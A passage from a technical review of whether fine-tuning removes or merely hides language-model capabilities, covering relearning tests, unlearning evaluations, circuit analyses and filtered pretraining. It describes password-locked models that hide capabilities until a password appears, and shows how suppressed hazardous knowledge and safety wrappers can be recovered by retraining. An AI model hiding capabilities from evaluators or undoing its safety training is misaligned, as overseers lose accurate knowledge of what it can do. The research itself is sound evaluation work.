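Researchers could also compare relearning with new learning in a single model. The models with the two lower priors never had to count c's in pretraining. After fine-tuning one of these models on b's, researchers could retrain one copy to count a's and another to count c's, at the same learning rate. Both copies would start with the same general skills, so if the first learned much faster, the fine-tuned model had probably kept something specific to counting a's.

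Speed also depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose that one weight $w$ has to reach the value $w^*$, and that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}h(w - w^*)^2$, where $h$ determines how steep it is. Each step of ordinary gradient descent at a rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta h$. To reduce a distance $D$ to a small distance $\epsilon$, the model needs about this many steps:

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(D/\epsilon)}{\eta h}$$

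With $\eta h = 0.01$ and a starting distance of $10\epsilon$, this takes about 230 steps. A model that starts ten times farther away, on a loss twice as steep, also takes about 230 steps. The number of steps therefore doesn't measure how much of a skill is missing. AdamW changes the formula because it rescales each step, but the speed would still depend on more than the starting distance.

Pretraining may produce a favourable starting point in this sense without teaching the task. Comparing against the filtered control corrects for much of this effect, because that model had nearly the same pretraining, whereas using an untrained network doesn't correct for it at all.

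Finally, the task may be easy for any capable model to learn. The story control's pretraining had included no twists, but after 3,000 steps it wrote them as often as most of the other models. If Jain and colleagues had tested only at that point and without the control, they might have mistaken new learning for revival.

### Testing on facts left out of retraining

Relearning tests have another weakness when the capability is factual knowledge. Training a model on a fact teaches it that fact, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model knew it before. This matters for machine unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data or information about weapons, from a trained model.

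Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time as a measure because it has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers its knowledge in 200 steps, we can't tell whether 200 is low enough to mean the knowledge was still there. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, since some methods by design make a model harder to fine-tune without removing what it knows.

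They instead retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. They first apply an unlearning method to a large set of facts, then split the set at random into $T$, for retraining, and $V$, for testing. The facts must be independent, so that learning those in $T$ doesn't help with guessing those in $V$. If retraining on the dates of some historical events brings back the dates of others, those other dates must still have been stored in the model after unlearning.

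This can work because the unlearning method was applied to both sets. If the method mainly trained the model not to output this type of fact, retraining on $T$ may undo that training for $V$ too. If it removed the information from the weights, retraining on $T$ cannot restore the answers in $V$.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948 but could have been 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

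$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

If the right answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. High accuracy on $V$ shows that this condition fails. Accuracy near chance suggests that it holds but doesn't prove it, since a different method might still extract the answers.

They mainly tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. A fourth set contained invented people with random birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing only one format.

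They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text. RMU disrupts the model's activations on harmful prompts and preserves them on others. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

Their main measure is the recovery rate:

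$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

Retraining the original model as well controls for any general improvement at answering such questions. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

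The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge remains, because guessing between four options gives 25% accuracy. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%. It would be about 83% if it counted only accuracy above chance.

For the invented birth years, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on these questions, as it might after fine-tuning on them, the models unlearned with those two methods did little better than guessing.

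Deeb and Roger, citing Jain and colleagues, suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of fine-tuned knowledge, so the difference could also come from something else about the birth years. But the difference is still a good reason not to test unlearning only on facts that researchers have just taught the model, because such tests could make a method look much more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

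They used the birth years for two further checks. First, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birth years. Its best score on the held-out questions was 31.2%, so learning some birth years helped little with the others. A score slightly above 25% is unsurprising, because they report the best result from several training settings and the samples are small.

The other check used a model built to contain hidden knowledge. The researchers trained only the first half of its layers on the birth years, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The weights that had learned the facts were unchanged, so the information had to still be in the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the facts brought it back to 83% on the others. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

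The hiding was also fairly selective. Unlearning targeted some people's birth years while trying to preserve those of others, and accuracy on the ones it tried to preserve was 82%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining might still miss facts if each were hidden in a separate place.

The design is hard to apply to a skill like counting. If we retrain a model on some strings and it then counts a's in new ones, it may have recovered its old counter or learned a new one. Learning to count means generalising from examples, so the strings can't be independent the way birth years are. Deeb and Roger make the same point about coding. For skills, researchers still need a comparison model that never had the capability.

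### Relearning tests in later work on unlearning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the concern about reteaching to standard evaluations. They show that some evaluations give the model substantial new information during the test, which can make a successful method look like a failure. They also find that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations. They conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works, and recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible and take account of the task the model will be used for.

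Some recent studies still retrain on the same facts that they test. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of the same name, does this with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious people. On one set of facts in a 3-billion-parameter model, the method scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and preserving other abilities, the best of eight methods. But BLADE and another leading method both performed worse after the model was retrained on the forgotten facts. Someone who already has the facts can therefore easily reverse the forgetting, but we can't tell from this test whether the model had kept them, because the retraining supplied them again.

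TOFU also requires researchers to fine-tune the model on the benchmark's facts before removing them. Given the results for birth years, a method that performs well on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

The natural control for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes comparison with such a model as the gold standard for classical machine unlearning. Retraining a modern language model for this purpose costs too much, so most studies use indirect measures. According to the survey, studies also don't share a single standard, which makes their results difficult to compare.

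With smaller models, it is practical to run the full control, a model trained on data filtered to exclude the capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this control as the gold standard and compares how quickly it and two other models relearn the capability. In the first, an unlearning method has suppressed the capability. The second starts from random weights and learns to imitate the suppressed model, a process known as distillation. It gets the same number of training steps as the original model. The experiments cover language and arithmetic.

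Matching the number of steps matters because a model with less training might relearn slowly only because it is worse in general. Starting from random weights also helps because the new network never contains the weights that held the suppressed capability, so anything it inherits must come through the other model's outputs. If the new network relearns as slowly as the filtered model, that is much better evidence of removal than a low score before retraining.

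Without a control, slow relearning can also come from a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. It measured recovery as the change in accuracy on that knowledge:

$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after retraining}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after unlearning}}$$

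The RMU model recovered 27 percentage points, and a model that used a variant called Adaptive-RMU recovered 30. Some other models recovered very little because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. Others had little to recover because unlearning had hardly changed them. A low $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}$ can therefore mean that unlearning removed nothing, severely damaged the model, or succeeded.

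Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring accuracy on the forgotten material before retraining, along with accuracy on unrelated tasks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also measured how much unlearning had changed each model's internal structure. Models with larger changes related to the forgotten material tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat a large internal change as proof that knowledge has gone.

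An unlearning method can ruin a model's general performance and still leave the targeted facts in its weights. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that standard scores such as accuracy can't show how much a model has forgotten, because small changes near its output can lower them while its internal features remain intact. These changes resemble the wrapper in the counting models. The study also finds that the amount of data needed for relearning depends on the type of material, so a threshold that works for one type may not work for another. In one case, forgetting seemed irreversible even though the model hadn't collapsed. Successful removal should look like this, but a failure to relearn under one study's conditions doesn't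 rule out recovery under others.

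## Combining the four tests on one model

Any of the four tests can mislead on its own, so one remedy is to run several and see whether they agree. Jain and colleagues use more than one for this reason. They argue that every tool has known pitfalls, so a finding that holds across different tools is less likely to come from a flaw in any one of them.

This is true only to the extent that the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a model has lost a capability, and each of three tests has a 20% chance of wrongly finding it. If the errors are independent, all three tests will be wrong only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). But if half of each test's errors have a common cause that makes all three wrong at once, all three will be wrong about 10% of the time.

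Agreement between the tests is also stronger evidence when they examine the same model, but Jain and colleagues didn't run all four on any one model. They plotted attention maps only for the compiled models and trained probes only on the grammar and story models. They pruned the compiled and grammar models, and used reverse fine-tuning on all three kinds. An attention map of a compiled model can't reveal a mistake in a probe of a grammar model, so part of the agreement is between findings about different models.

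### What the tests have in common

Probing, pruning for revival and reverse fine-tuning all use strings labelled with the number of a's, so each test could introduce part of what it finds. All three could also be detecting the same leftover information. For example, a model might track how common each letter is, because this helps it predict the next one, without having learned to report a count. A probe could read the number of a's from its activations, a few deletions might let that number reach the output, and a little training probably would. Running the same tests on a model pretrained without any requests about a's would expose this problem, because that model would also give positive results.

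Another shared assumption is that specific components control specific capabilities. *SCALPEL* (2026) criticizes methods that attribute capabilities to components for assuming this, since in practice one component can serve several capabilities and one capability can be spread over many components. The problem affects attention maps, ablation and pruning, but not reverse fine-tuning, which does not locate capabilities. Agreement between pruning and reverse fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two ways of choosing neurons to prune.

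### How much each test can add

The tests differ greatly in how much the labels could contribute. These are upper limits for the grammar model:

| Test | What researchers can set using the labels | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | At most, which of the 36 heads to show | About 5 bits |
| Pruning | Which 10 of 1,000 candidate neurons to delete | About 78 bits |
| Linear probe | 192 weights and a constant for each possible answer | About 7,900 numbers for counts from 0 to 40 |
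| Reverse fine-tuning | Every weight in the model | About 3 million numbers |

A map trains nothing. The figure for pruning is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices:

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78$$

If pruning restores a skill with ten deletions, the model can't have learned thousands of new weights from the labels. Reverse fine-tuning, however, could in principle train the whole counter from scratch.

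These limits don't show how much a test adds. A probe may use only one direction out of the thousands of numbers available to it, and reverse fine-tuning may need only a small change. A few bits can also achieve a lot if they select from something powerful. In Python, the expression `s[-40:].count("a")` counts the a's in the last 40 positions of a string. Its 18 characters take 144 bits, fewer than are needed to choose 15 rows out of 10,000. It is this short because counting is built into Python. Specifying a counter in a neural network would take many more bits, unless the network already contained one. If it has a general counter that takes the letter as an input, a few bits could point that counter at a's, even if the model had never counted a's before.

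Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put different kinds of adaptation on one scale. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

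The program can contain training data, new weights or a prompt, all of which count toward its length. No one can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound. In the experiments, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a language model to perform well on some tasks. Pretrained models could also reach strong performance, but typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that developers do before release, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

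A test that adds very little information to a model can miss a capability that is present but takes more to elicit, so a negative pruning result is weak evidence that the capability was deleted. A test that adds gigabytes could elicit the capability, but it could also teach the model something it didn't already have.

For reverse fine-tuning, researchers can estimate what the labels added during the run itself. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose this measure:

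$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example. The second is the total loss we would expect from the finished model, $\theta^*$, on the same number of new examples. If we measure loss in bits, the difference estimates how much information the model learned that helps it with new examples. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

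Suppose a fine-tuned model starts 3 bits per string above its final loss and recovers after 500 strings, while a control with the same initial excess takes 20,000. If the excess falls linearly to zero, it adds up to about 750 bits for the fine-tuned model and 30,000 for the control. Comparing these totals would be more informative than comparing steps alone, because they also reflect how wrong each model was during training. The totals depend on the training method, so both models need the same optimizer and learning rate. Learning how to format an answer can also inflate the early losses, so researchers should score only the answer itself.

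Even this measure can't fully separate recovery from learning. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules fits an example, seeing that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, although a yes/no label carries at most one bit on average. A small total could mean that the labels selected an intact counter for a's, or that they selected a general counter and set which letter it counts.

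### What different patterns of results mean

The tests measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. The table applies only if each result has held up against a suitable control.

| Pattern | Conclusion it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable, revived by pruning and relearned faster than the control | The capability probably survived, and something was blocking it | Where it is |
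| Decodable, but neither revived by pruning nor relearned faster than the control | The information is present | Whether the model can still turn it into an answer |
| Not linearly decodable, but relearned much faster than the control | The model kept something useful for the task | Whether it kept the whole capability in another form, or only parts of it |
| Revived by pruning, but not decodable beforehand | The remaining weights can do the task | Whether pruning uncovered the capability or created it |
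| Removing a part breaks the capability, but the answer isn't decodable there | The model needs that part | Whether the part does an early step or controls another part |
| Decodable at a site, but removing the information there changes nothing | The model doesn't need that copy | Whether it uses another copy or a later one |
| Negative on all tests | There is no evidence that the capability survived | Whether these tests would have found it |

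A model can depend on a part even when no probe could read the answer from it. In the compiled counter, for example, the first block checks whether each letter is an *a*. The result at any one position is only a yes or no, so a probe there can't recover the count, but the model can't count without this check. Huang and Chang found something similar in the middle layers of their vision transformer. When they patched an object from an image of three objects into an image of one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The patches seem to have carried only a rough signal about the total.

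The reverse case is also common. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model uses its estimate of the user's expertise. A probe decoded this estimate best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36. If the researchers had intervened only at layer 8, they might have concluded that the model never used the estimate.

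*Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) explains both mismatches with causal diagrams. In the first diagram, $X_2$ causes $X_1$, which causes the response $R$. A decoder that already has $X_1$ gains nothing from $X_2$, even though $X_2$ is a cause. In the second, a hidden factor causes $X_1$, $X_2$ and $R$, so both features help to predict the response without causing it. In a transformer, the input can be the hidden factor, because it determines both the answer and many activations that the model never uses to produce the answer.

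Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show the value of applying several tests to the same models. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to match brackets. Linear probes predicted how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 in harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes used didn't lower accuracy at all. The attention map better indicated what the models relied on. In the main models, the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the opening bracket that needed closing. In the harder versions, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

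The random connection is a weak control because it usually carries almost no attention, but activation patching supported the same conclusion. Copying activations from a correct run into a corrupted one recovered nothing when done before the second layer's attention step and everything when done after it. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the nesting information helps the model work out where to attend, so the model may use this information even though it isn't needed in the residual stream.

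### Applying the patterns to the counting models

The next table collects the results for models fine-tuned to count b's. The grammar model shown is the version with the 0.1% prior, which had rarely counted b's in pretraining. "Revived" refers to the counting of a's.

| Model and fine-tuning rate | Strings with the link | Map shows attention to a's | Probe finds the number of a's | Pruning | Reverse fine-tuning |
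|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, 0.1 | None | Pattern distorted | Not tested | Not revived | Unclear |
| Compiled, 0.1 | All | Yes | Not tested | Not revived | Unclear |
| Compiled, 0.01 | None | Partly | Not tested | Not revived | Revived |
| Compiled, 0.01 | All | Yes | Not tested | Revived | Revived |
| Compiled, 0.001 | None | Yes | Not tested | Not revived | Not reported |
| Compiled, 0.001 | All | Yes | Not tested | Revived | Not reported |
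| Grammar, 0.0001 | None | Not tested | Less accurately | Not revived | Revived |
| Grammar, 0.0001 | All | Not tested | Less accurately | Revived | Revived |
| Grammar, 0.00001 | None | Not tested | Less accurately | Not revived | Not reported |
| Grammar, 0.00001 | All | Not tested | Less accurately | Revived | Not reported |
| Grammar, 0.000001 | None | Not tested | Yes | Revived | Not reported |
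| Grammar, 0.000001 | All | Not tested | Yes | Revived | Not reported |

For reverse fine-tuning, "not reported" means that Jain and colleagues give no results clearly tied to that fine-tuning rate. The tests agree best for the compiled model fine-tuned at 0.01 on linked strings, where the map, pruning and reverse fine-tuning all suggest that the old counter survived. In the grammar model, probes and pruning agree at the lowest rate.

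Without the link, reverse fine-tuning succeeded in two cases where pruning failed. Counting returned almost perfectly in the compiled model, so the deletions had probably missed a change spread over many weights. The grammar model is less clear, because its probes had become less accurate and models with this prior relearned only somewhat sooner than the control. It kept something useful, but the evidence doesn't show that it kept the whole counter.

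Retraining failed to revive counting in the compiled model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.1, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the high rate had damaged the counter. But they also say that the counter is still present at this rate when every string has the link, because the model still attends to a's. Both statements could be true if the model that failed to revive was trained without the link, but Jain and colleagues don't say which data it was trained on. The retraining rate was also a hundred times lower than the fine-tuning rate, so it may have been too low to undo the changes. Probing the dimensions that originally held the count could help show whether the counter survived.

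No one ablated parts of these models to see whether a working skill would break. So although we have evidence that the grammar model's ability to count a's often survived, we have almost none about which parts do the counting.

### A protocol for a new claim

Suppose researchers want to test this claim: "After fine-tuning on b's, our grammar model still has its old counter for a's, and the counter depends on head 2 in block 3." The claim has two parts, whether the counter survived and where it is located, and either part could be false while the other is true.

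1. **Fix the range and the models.** The range could be strings of 250 letters with no link between the two counts. The comparison models should have the same pretraining, but without any requests about a's, followed by the same fine-tuning on b's.

2. **Write down what each test should show.** If the claim is true, the head's attention should follow the a's when they move. A probe should recover the count almost as well as it did before fine-tuning, and much better than in the comparison models. Replacing the head's output in the pretrained model should ruin the counting of a's but leave the naming of a letter at a given position mostly intact. Pruning should restore the skill, and the fine-tuned models should relearn it sooner than the comparison models.

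3. **Match the controls to the test.** For ablation, the control should be other heads with outputs of similar size, like the matched weights that Kum and colleagues used. For pruning, researchers should delete random neurons and also run the full procedure on the comparison models. A small gain isn't enough, given the improvements that Nguyen and colleagues got just by removing heads.

4. **Check that the tests can find a hidden skill.** Greenblatt, Roger and Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. A model like this provides a positive control. If pruning can't revive a skill that researchers hid themselves, its failure on the real model means little.

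5. **Separate selection from testing.** One set of strings should be used only to choose the head, the neurons and the probe's settings, and another only for the final scores. It also helps to hold out a whole task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one hidden capability could bring back others. Here, researchers could retrain the model to count a's and then test whether it can find the sixth *a* again, provided that fine-tuning had suppressed that skill too. The counting labels don't directly teach this task, so a recovery that doesn't occur in the comparison models would be strong evidence of survival.

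6. **Repeat everything from several random seeds.** Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance can split into two groups across seeds, with some models succeeding and others failing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such sudden gains to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, based on models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. A single slow comparison model may therefore just have been unlucky. With five seeds per group, all five fine-tuned models would relearn before all five comparison models only 0.4% of the time if the groups were really alike. Researchers should report each seed, because an average can describe a model that doesn't exist.

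7. **Test the location again after revival.** If the old counter has returned, replacing the output of head 2 in block 3 should break it again. If the revived model no longer needs that head, it may have built a new counter or moved the old one.

Finally, the researchers should decide in advance which results would count against each part of the claim. They should drop the claim about location if replacing the head's output in the pretrained model harms the counting of a's no more than replacing the outputs of the matched heads. They should drop the claim about survival if the fine-tuned models relearn no sooner than the comparison models and pruning helps both equally, provided the same tests detected the deliberately hidden skill. High probe accuracy would not be a reason to keep the claim, because it would show only that the number of a's can still be read from the model's activations.

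## Whether the small-model findings hold in larger models

Studies of models trained on ordinary text tend to compare the components behind a skill before and after fine-tuning, or to compare the model with one that never had the skill. Unlike the counting experiments, they can't start from a known program or a list of pretraining tasks.

Jain and colleagues support their conclusions by citing two studies from about the same time. They report that both studies claim fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's capabilities. The first is Kotha and colleagues (2023), who studied apparent forgetting, and the second is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024).

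### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues gave language models descriptions of the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", then asked them to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, even though the task involves no arithmetic.

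They began by looking for a circuit in LLaMA-7B, meaning a small set of components that can do the task together. To find it, they replaced the signal that one attention head sends to another with the signal from an unrelated description, and kept the connections whose replacement hurt the answer most. After they dropped heads that contributed little, 72 remained. They then applied mean ablation to every other head in each of the four models, leaving the MLPs alone:

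| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with LLaMA-7B's 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less, so the old circuit still works in the fine-tuned models. Its heads also seem to have kept their functions. Some encode the position of the correct object. When Prakash and colleagues copied these heads' activations from a description in which the answer came third, for example, the models tended to name the third object in the current description.

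The evidence that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit is weaker. A separate search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning inserted new components. But their method doesn't determine how many heads to include. They started with 90 in LLaMA-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model before dropping any, so the difference in size partly reflects that choice. Goat-7B's circuit also works in LLaMA-7B, where it scores 77%, compared with 66% for the whole model. Many of the extra heads could apparently help with the task before fine-tuning, and other heads in LLaMA-7B may have been lowering its score.

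Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B while both processed the same description. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but this may only be because those outputs already contained the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy a lot. This result is more informative because LLaMA-7B's own later heads still had to use that position to find the object, so the models must represent position in compatible ways.

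This was an easier test of whether a capability survives fine-tuning than the counting experiments were. Training on arithmetic does not penalize a model for tracking objects, whereas Jain and colleagues trained some models to give wrong answers on prompts that called for the old skill. Prakash and colleagues also caution that they studied only one task.

### Learning a task the model does badly

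In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies used tasks that models could already do well, where fine-tuning has little to change, so they chose mathematical tasks with more room for improvement. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences.

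Wang and colleagues used gradients at several points during fine-tuning to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Relative to their starting numbers, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as much as its components. They conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The largest model changed most, but the three also differ in design, so size may not be the reason.

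Some of this difference would appear even without learning. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so a slightly noisy search will make connections look less stable than components. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different examples, as Kum and colleagues did for code, would show how much of the change is noise. Wang and colleagues measured how much the circuits varied when they altered the examples, but didn't compare this variation with the changes during fine-tuning.

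The "before" circuits are also hard to interpret because they reproduce most of the behaviour of the original model, which usually gets the answer wrong. We would expect a circuit that mostly fails at addition to differ from one that succeeds.

Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the changed connections matter by giving LoRA more trainable parameters in the five layers where connections had changed most. Accuracy on sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when the extra parameters went to five random layers. On the other four tasks in the main comparison, the advantage was between 0.5 and 5.2 points. For sequences, however, they also doubled the learning rate in the chosen layers, and they don't say whether they did the same for the random ones.

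Even if the rewiring is real, it doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues studied how a model learns a new task and didn't test whether it loses old abilities. A model could build a new circuit for addition and still keep everything it could do before.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The experiments so far all used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers it is given. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers after a reward function scores them (*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). We might expect reinforcement learning to disturb old capabilities less, since it strengthens answers the model can already produce, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text it would rarely write.

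*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how well the two methods preserve the circuits behind pretrained capabilities, and argues that reinforcement learning preserves them better. But according to a summary in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that activations became stronger and less concentrated in a few connections after reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers. Changes after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, were weaker or inconsistent. We can't tell from stronger activations whether an old skill has survived, because a model could be using the same circuit more intensely or using a different one.

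*Many Biases, One Circuit* also describes a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) that bears more directly on whether pretrained abilities survive fine-tuning. They found that DPO bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it, much like a wrapper in the counting models.

### Training a behaviour into a chosen place

When researchers search for a circuit after fine-tuning, they can miss other routes that produce the same behaviour. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, instead force the new behaviour into a limited part of the model during training. They write the weights as:

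$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W$$

This rewrites the formula that Panigrahi and colleagues used for grafting, with $W_{\text{base}}$ as the original weights, $\Delta W$ as the changes from fine-tuning and $M$ as the mask. They chose a mask for a model whose fine-tuning was already finished. Lin and colleagues continue to train $\Delta W$ while they choose the mask, so the behaviour can move into the changes that remain. They shrink the mask as far as they can while keeping the loss on the new behaviour below a fixed limit:

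$$\min_{M,\,\Delta W}\ \text{size}(M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(M, \Delta W) \le \epsilon$$

They call the remaining changes a carrier and describe it as necessary "by construction". Every weight outside the carrier has its original value, so undoing the carrier's changes restores the original model exactly. If that model lacked the behaviour, the behaviour must depend on the carrier. The same argument applies to the full set of changes in any fine-tuned model, but the method finds a smaller set. The argument doesn't show that every part of the carrier is necessary, or that the carrier could produce the behaviour without the original weights around it.

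In the clearest test, four models were fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to every request. They never did this before fine-tuning, but did it at least 97.5% of the time when only the carrier's changes were kept. The mask had switched off 73 to 78% of the changes in three models but only 38% in Vicuna-7B. Even for this very simple behaviour, the carriers were therefore much larger than the handful of neurons that Jain and colleagues deleted.

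Writing in the style of Shakespeare was harder to confine. Although the mask switched off only 30 to 55% of the changes, the models still lost much of the style. On a scale from 0 to 5, they scored 0.79 to 1.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.26 to 1.18 with the mask. Lin and colleagues suggest that a style is spread more widely through a model than a fixed answer is.

They then tried to switch the behaviours off without changing any weights. They trained a trigger, a sequence of 20 vectors placed before the prompt, to make the carrier's activations and the model's output match the original model's. With the trigger, "I don't know" appeared in at most 1% of answers. The trigger itself could have supplied some information, since its 20 vectors contain about 82,000 numbers when the stream is 4,096 wide. But it could hardly have given the model a general ability to answer questions, so that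 ability had probably survived.

Lin and colleagues also trained triggers for ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six comparisons, the models with carriers ended up closer to the original, and the researchers attribute this to the carrier's structure. But these models may have been closer to begin with, because the mask had already undone many of the changes. Mistral-7B's general-knowledge score, for example, fell from 59.8% to 50.1% after ordinary safety fine-tuning but was 57.0% with the carrier, even without a trigger. A fairer comparison would measure how far each trigger moved its model as well as where the model ended up.

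A carrier made this way can't show where ordinary fine-tuning would have put the behaviour, but it could serve as a positive control for methods used to find carriers.

### Pretraining without the capability

Pretraining a filtered control for a large model is expensive, so researchers rarely do it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did it in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, about 75 times the size of the story model. They wanted to know whether leaving hazardous biology out of the training data would make a model safer to release than suppressing the knowledge afterwards.

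O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones had as much training as the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers also took the unfiltered model and suppressed the knowledge that the filters targeted. They did this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

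The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on relevant text. Earlier methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. This gap is good evidence that the earlier methods mostly leave the knowledge in place, as Jain and colleagues would expect.

Training the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous material gave even stronger evidence. The suppressed models quickly regained their knowledge, but the filtered models did not. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught specialised biology, so the suppressed models must still have had that knowledge. Jain and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. This result shows something similar in a much larger model.

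The filtered models are an imperfect control because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, so the models also missed harmless documents that might have helped them learn the subject later. Slow relearning could partly reflect this missing background. The knowledge was also hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could therefore appear to relearn the subject just by getting better at such tests. To address this, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

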